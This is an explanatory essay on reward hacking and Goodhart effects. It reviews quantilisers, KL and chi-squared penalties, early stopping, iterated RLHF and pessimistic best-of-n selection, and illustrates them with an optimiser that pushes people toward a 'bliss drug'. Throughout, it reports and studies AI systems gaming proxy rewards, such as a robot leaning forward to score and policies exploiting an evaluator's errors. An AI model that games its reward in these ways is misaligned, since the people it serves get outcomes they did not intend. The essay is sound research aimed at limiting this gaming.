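The researchers used an image generator whose early layers control large features, such as an object's shape and position, and whose later layers control texture and colour. They gradually adjusted the values inside the generator until the classifier gave a wrong label they had chosen in advance. In one example, the classifier labelled a picture of a volcano "goldfish" after the search darkened the sky, added lava and put a rock in the foreground. People checked whether the original label still applied, and the researchers discarded pictures where it did not.

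The table gives the average size of the change needed, in the study's units. A larger number means a more robust classifier. All three classifiers have the same basic design, ResNet50.

| Classifier | Any features | Large features only | Fine features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.2 | 89 | 7.4 |
| Pixel-robust, first version | 36 | 33 | 141 |
| Pixel-robust, second version | 35 | 29 | 102 |

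Classifiers trained to resist pixel changes were much more robust to changes in fine features but much less robust to changes in large ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that a classifier that can't rely on texture has to rely more on the overall scene, so changes to the scene affect it more. They call adversarial training "counterproductive" for changes of meaning, but it was counterproductive only for the large features. When the search could change anything, it needed changes more than eight times as large to fool the pixel-robust classifiers as to fool ordinary ones.

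The 2020 study covers only a few classifiers on artificial pictures, but it shows that making a classifier more robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another. A developer therefore has to choose which changes to train against. For happiness, changes to pixels are rarely the problem. An optimiser that arranges people's lives will change who is in the picture, what they are doing and why, and training a classifier to ignore specks of noise might make it easier to mislead in these ways.

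### Who labels the strange cases

People can see whether a picture still shows a volcano, so Dunn and colleagues could discard pictures whose true label had changed. In a similar study of happiness, researchers might gradually turn a picture of a contented person into one of a sedated person, and the judges would not agree on when the label changed. The researchers could not then tell the classifier's mistakes from reasonable answers.

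The training methods have the same difficulty. Hein and colleagues knew that noise was not a dog, Rashid and colleagues knew that their outside images belonged to none of the classes, and Bukharin and colleagues could assume that an answer made of repeated prompts was worse than a normal one. They could all produce thousands of correct labels without asking anyone. KWIK learning and concept extrapolation do ask people, but they depend on the answers those people give.

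Suppose 60% of people would call the person on the bliss drug happy. A majority of a nine-person panel would then say "happy" about 73% of the time, and two such panels would disagree about 39% of the time. An evaluator trained on one panel's verdict would be confident, but its answer would depend on who was on that panel. Larger panels give more stable verdicts, but only by labelling the case as if everyone agreed with the narrow majority.

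The developer could keep the whole split and train the evaluator to answer 60%, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they kept the spread of viewers' emotions. This is better because it removes the false certainty about that case. The developer must still decide whose opinions to count, since people from other cultures might split differently. The optimiser would also receive only a score of 60% for the drug, so the developer must decide whether it should avoid such a case or treat it as three-fifths as good as a certain success. More labels cannot settle this, because it depends on what the system is for.

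The search also keeps producing new cases. Once the developer has decided how to label the drug case, the next candidate may be a person who has forgotten every disappointment, or one whom an AI has persuaded to want very little. Labels are least reliable on the cases that most need them, and the developer has to collect about 90 opinions on each case to know even roughly how people divide.

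## Tests of ways to limit the optimiser

A developer can also leave the evaluator's mistakes in place and limit the search that finds them. Turner wanted to avoid building agents that search for high evaluations at all. The methods below allow such a search but limit how far it goes, or collect new labels as it proceeds. Most of them lose some real improvement because they exclude some good options.

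### Choosing at random from the top few per cent

One simple way to limit an optimiser, suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, is to let an AI accept any plan that meets a threshold instead of looking for the best one. But extreme plans can meet a threshold too, a flaw Bostrom acknowledged. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, an AI needs a plan with a 99.9% chance of producing at least 1,234,567 paper clips, and the first plan it considers is to make as many as physically possible.

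Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser as an alternative. It starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her main result, a limit on the expected harm that the score leaves out.

The proof is short. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q leaves probabilities that add up to q, so the quantiliser divides each one by q to make them add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as probable as it was:

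new probability of an action ≤ (trusted probability) / q

If hidden costs are never negative, multiplying both sides by each action's cost and adding up gives

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (expected cost of the trusted distribution) / q

With q = 0.01, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster becomes at most one in ten. This bound holds however large the evaluator's errors are and wherever they occur. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. An output can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so best-of-100 makes no output more than 100 times as probable as it is in a single sample.

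The choice of q matters in the earlier example of the dinner, the television and the bliss drug. The model suggests the drug 2% of the time, and the evaluator gives it the highest score.

| q | Share of outputs that are the drug | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.4 |

A mild quantiliser mostly replaces television with dinner, while a strict one selects only the drug. Like a conservative concept, a quantiliser based on what people ordinarily do protects better against molecular smileys than against drugs.

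*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on hidden benefits. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden harm of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 1,000. The average net harm is zero, but a quantiliser whose top-scoring actions all came from the harmful half would cause a harm of 1,000. Carey proved that if hidden harms and benefits can be of any size, only imitating the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

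Repeated choices also weaken the protection. If a system picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10 billion times as probable as it would be without this selection. A disaster that takes ten steps could then go from practically impossible to likely, even though each step looks only mildly selective.

Taylor and colleagues think the main problem is finding a suitable distribution. It has to be safe to pick an action from it at random, and a random action from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task. If only one trusted action in a million would solve the task, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 chooses such an action at most once in 10,000 attempts.

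Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. In one, the system had to make a one-legged robot hop, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. In all three tasks, the ordinary learner got a high proxy score and a low true score, and the quantilisers got a higher true score.

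The quantilisers did less well against plain imitation of all the demonstrations, clearly beating it only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and doing somewhat worse on the other two. Carey therefore overstates the results in saying that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks. Theory had suggested that quantilisation would do best at video pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. In practice, a small q also leaves few demonstrations to learn from. With q = 0.01, only about four of the 380 pinball games remain.

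### Penalties on KL and chi-squared divergence

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty. KL divergence averages logarithms, so an output that has become 1,000 times as probable contributes only 6.9. Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, minus 1:

χ² = average over new outputs of ( new probability / old probability − 1 )

The same output contributes 999, so a chi-squared penalty is much harsher on outputs that used to be very rare.

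A quantiliser with q = 0.01 makes no output more than 100 times as probable as it is under the base distribution. Its chi-squared divergence from that distribution is 99, and its KL divergence is 4.6 nats. The table shows how probable a disaster could become if a developer imposed only one of these three values as a limit.

| Original chance of disaster | Ratio of at most 100 | Chi-squared of at most 99 | KL of at most 4.6 nats |
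|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 32% | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |

These are worst cases, and ordinary training may be far from them, but they show that a modest KL divergence does not guarantee that rare disasters stay rare. A penalty is also weaker than a fixed limit, because an optimiser can incur a large penalty to gain a larger reward. When the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can fail completely.

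When a system acts over many steps, small departures from a trusted policy can add up to serious harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated system that controls insulin for people with diabetes, with a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the price of insulin. At each step the system gives only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy would, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the system for differing from the trusted policy in the states it visits and the actions it takes there.

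They define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under the original policy. Let r be that correlation, and measure each gain in standard deviations under the original policy. They proved that

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ) / r

where χ² compares the states and actions of the new policy with those of the original one. The example of the three outputs has only one step, and its correlation is 0.88. If the optimiser ends up with 96% dinner and 4% drug, the formula guarantees an average acceptability of at least 0.83, up from 0.743. The actual figure is 0.88. If it ends up with the drug alone, the formula guarantees only 0.37, and the actual figure is 0.4. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that almost no penalty on the actions alone can provide a bound like this over many steps.

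The penalties were tested on simulated traffic, a simulated pandemic, the glucose task and a language model. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better).

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
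| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty was disastrous in every case. In traffic, adding the chi-squared penalty achieved 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved, and in glucose control it achieved 86%. In the pandemic, the penalty avoided disaster but achieved only 11% of that improvement.

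The evidence for penalising the states visited is stronger than the evidence for using chi-squared instead of KL. A KL penalty on states and actions reached −48.9 on the glucose task, almost as good as chi-squared. For a language model that gives a single answer, penalising actions and penalising states are equivalent, and the difference between 16.81 and 16.94 is smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. The table also uses the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer could identify only by measuring the true reward.

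According to the theory, the penalty should be proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the score and the true reward, so it approaches zero as r approaches 1. If a developer estimated r from a small sample with no disputed cases, the score might seem to track happiness almost perfectly, and the penalty would be too weak. When people disagree about what the true reward is, r also depends on whose account of happiness the developer uses.

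### Stopping before the objectives part

Another way to limit the optimiser is to stop training early. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used geometry to work out when to stop. They studied Markov decision processes, simplified worlds in which an agent's state and action determine the probabilities of its next state. They described each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

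The possible lists form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward increases fastest in one direction. If the proxy and true rewards' directions are less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first increases both. But once the policy reaches a side, it can't continue straight ahead and has to move along that side, which may lower the true reward.

A two-number example shows this. Let x be the time a person spends with friends and y the time they spend on the bliss drug, each between 0 and 1. The evaluator's score is x + 0.3y, but the intended value is x − 0.3y. The directions in which these two quantities increase fastest are about 33° apart. The optimiser starts with both numbers at 0 and moves in whichever direction increases the evaluator's score fastest.

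| Point | x | y | Score | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the limit on x | 1 | 0.3 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| Highest score | 1 | 1 | 1.30 | 0.70 |

Once time with friends reaches its maximum, only more drug use can raise the score. After this turn, the score rises by 0.3 per unit of distance instead of 1.04. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown to decide when to stop training. Given an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards, training should stop once the score's rate of increase falls below the proxy's steepest possible rate multiplied by sin θ. For θ = 33°, the threshold is 0.57, so training stops at the turn. If the developer had wrongly assumed that the angle was at most 10°, the threshold would be 0.18, and training would continue while the intended value fell.

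The rule is pessimistic because it stops when any reward within the angle θ could start to fall. If a hedonist is right that time on the drug makes life better, and the score has the correct weights, stopping at the turn loses 16% of the possible value. In this example, the rule stops exactly where the hedonist and the drug's critics begin to disagree, but only because θ was large enough to include both views.

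Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial worlds, such as grids with rewards in different squares. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time. But it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

Those worlds had at most a few hundred states. The method needs an estimate of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and for large systems that estimate could be noisy and take a lot of computation. A developer might estimate θ by asking experts to judge the true reward, but if the estimate of θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

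Best-of-n also has an optimal stopping point, the value of n where the true reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the hacking threshold. Finding it presumably requires some measurement of true quality.

### Collecting new labels as the policy moves

Repeated relabelling updates the evaluator while the search continues. People label the current policy's outputs, and developers retrain the reward model on those labels, then train the policy against the new version. This resembles Hibbard's revised 2004 plan, in which the recogniser keeps learning.

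Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this process. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better answer in each pair. The proxy reward models had only 70 million or 160 million parameters.

Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds as the proxies came closer to the gold model. In most versions of the method, the gains shrank after three rounds, and every version still overoptimised slightly after four. Keeping the labels from all earlier rounds worked much better than the alternatives, but training the reward model then takes more compute each round.

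The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting from the original model in each round was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even after the reward model improved.

This test is some of the most direct evidence on whether correction can keep up with a search, a question Hibbard and Yudkowsky could not settle. Correction nearly kept up, but the policy was small, and the labels came from a model that always gives the same pair the same label. With human labellers giving about 90 opinions on each disputed case, 1,000 judgements per round would cover only 11 disputed cases.

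Some researchers have tried to update the reward model without any new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* argues that full retraining in every round takes too much compute. Its method instead gives the reward model access to the policy's internal values and retrains only a small part of the reward model. This raised win rates on a standard chat benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0% over ordinary training. But each training pair consists of the answers to a prompt that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest. If the reward model already gives the bliss drug the top score, the update uses that as the correct answer.

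### Pessimistic selection

A developer can change how best-of-n selection uses the scores instead of searching for the ideal n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows, and proposed a method that does not. The method draws many answers and then accepts or rejects them at random, with the same effect as a chi-squared penalty. That penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by an amount that rises linearly with its score, or by zero if the score is too low. With a KL penalty, the amount rises exponentially.

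The difference is large when a rare answer has a very high score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mistakenly scores 10 and all the others correctly score 1. The KL and chi-squared penalties in the table are equally strong for small changes.

| Method | How often it returns the overrated answer |
|---|---|
| No selection | 0.1% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% |
| Best-of-10,000 | nearly always |
| KL penalty | 89% |
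| Chi-squared penalty | 1% |

The same caution lowers quality when the evaluator is right. If the rare answer really is worth 10, the pessimistic method returns it only 1% of the time, so its average quality is 1.09, whereas best-of-10,000 would average almost 10.

Huang and colleagues tested pessimistic selection on school mathematics problems. With best-of-n, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, although the selected answers' scores kept rising. Accuracy did not fall with pessimistic selection, and in several cases it also reached a higher peak. In theory, best-of-n can be just as good if the model often produces good answers and the developer picks the right n. The main practical advantage of pessimistic selection is that drawing too many samples does no harm, though a developer still has to choose how pessimistic to be.

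### When the good outcomes are rare too

Pessimistic selection depends on coverage, which is how often the original model produces good answers. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) makes the same point about all methods that select among a model's outputs. If good answers are too rare, the samples won't include any to select.

Drawing more samples does not fully solve this, because the evaluator may be unreliable about rare answers. An evaluator with a mean squared error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 could be exactly right about 99% of the model's answers and completely wrong about the other 1%. If the good answers are in that 1%, the scores may not help identify them.

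Huang and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every selection method, however much computation it uses. Let C measure how rare the good answers are, so that C is 100 when they make up 1% of the model's output. For any method, there is a case with the given average error in which its result falls short of the good answers by at least

¼ · √( C × mean squared error )

With a mean squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is 0.1 when about 6% of answers are good and 0.25 when 1% are.

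Developers can improve coverage by training the original model to produce good answers more often. In mathematics, they can check which answers are correct. To do the same for happiness, they would need examples of lives that people agree are better than those in the existing data.

MIRI gives the example of an AI that is supposed to cure cancer and finds that it can reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. A quantiliser would be unlikely to choose this plan, because people hardly ever propose anything like it. For the same reason, it would be just as unlikely to choose the plan that would actually cure cancer.
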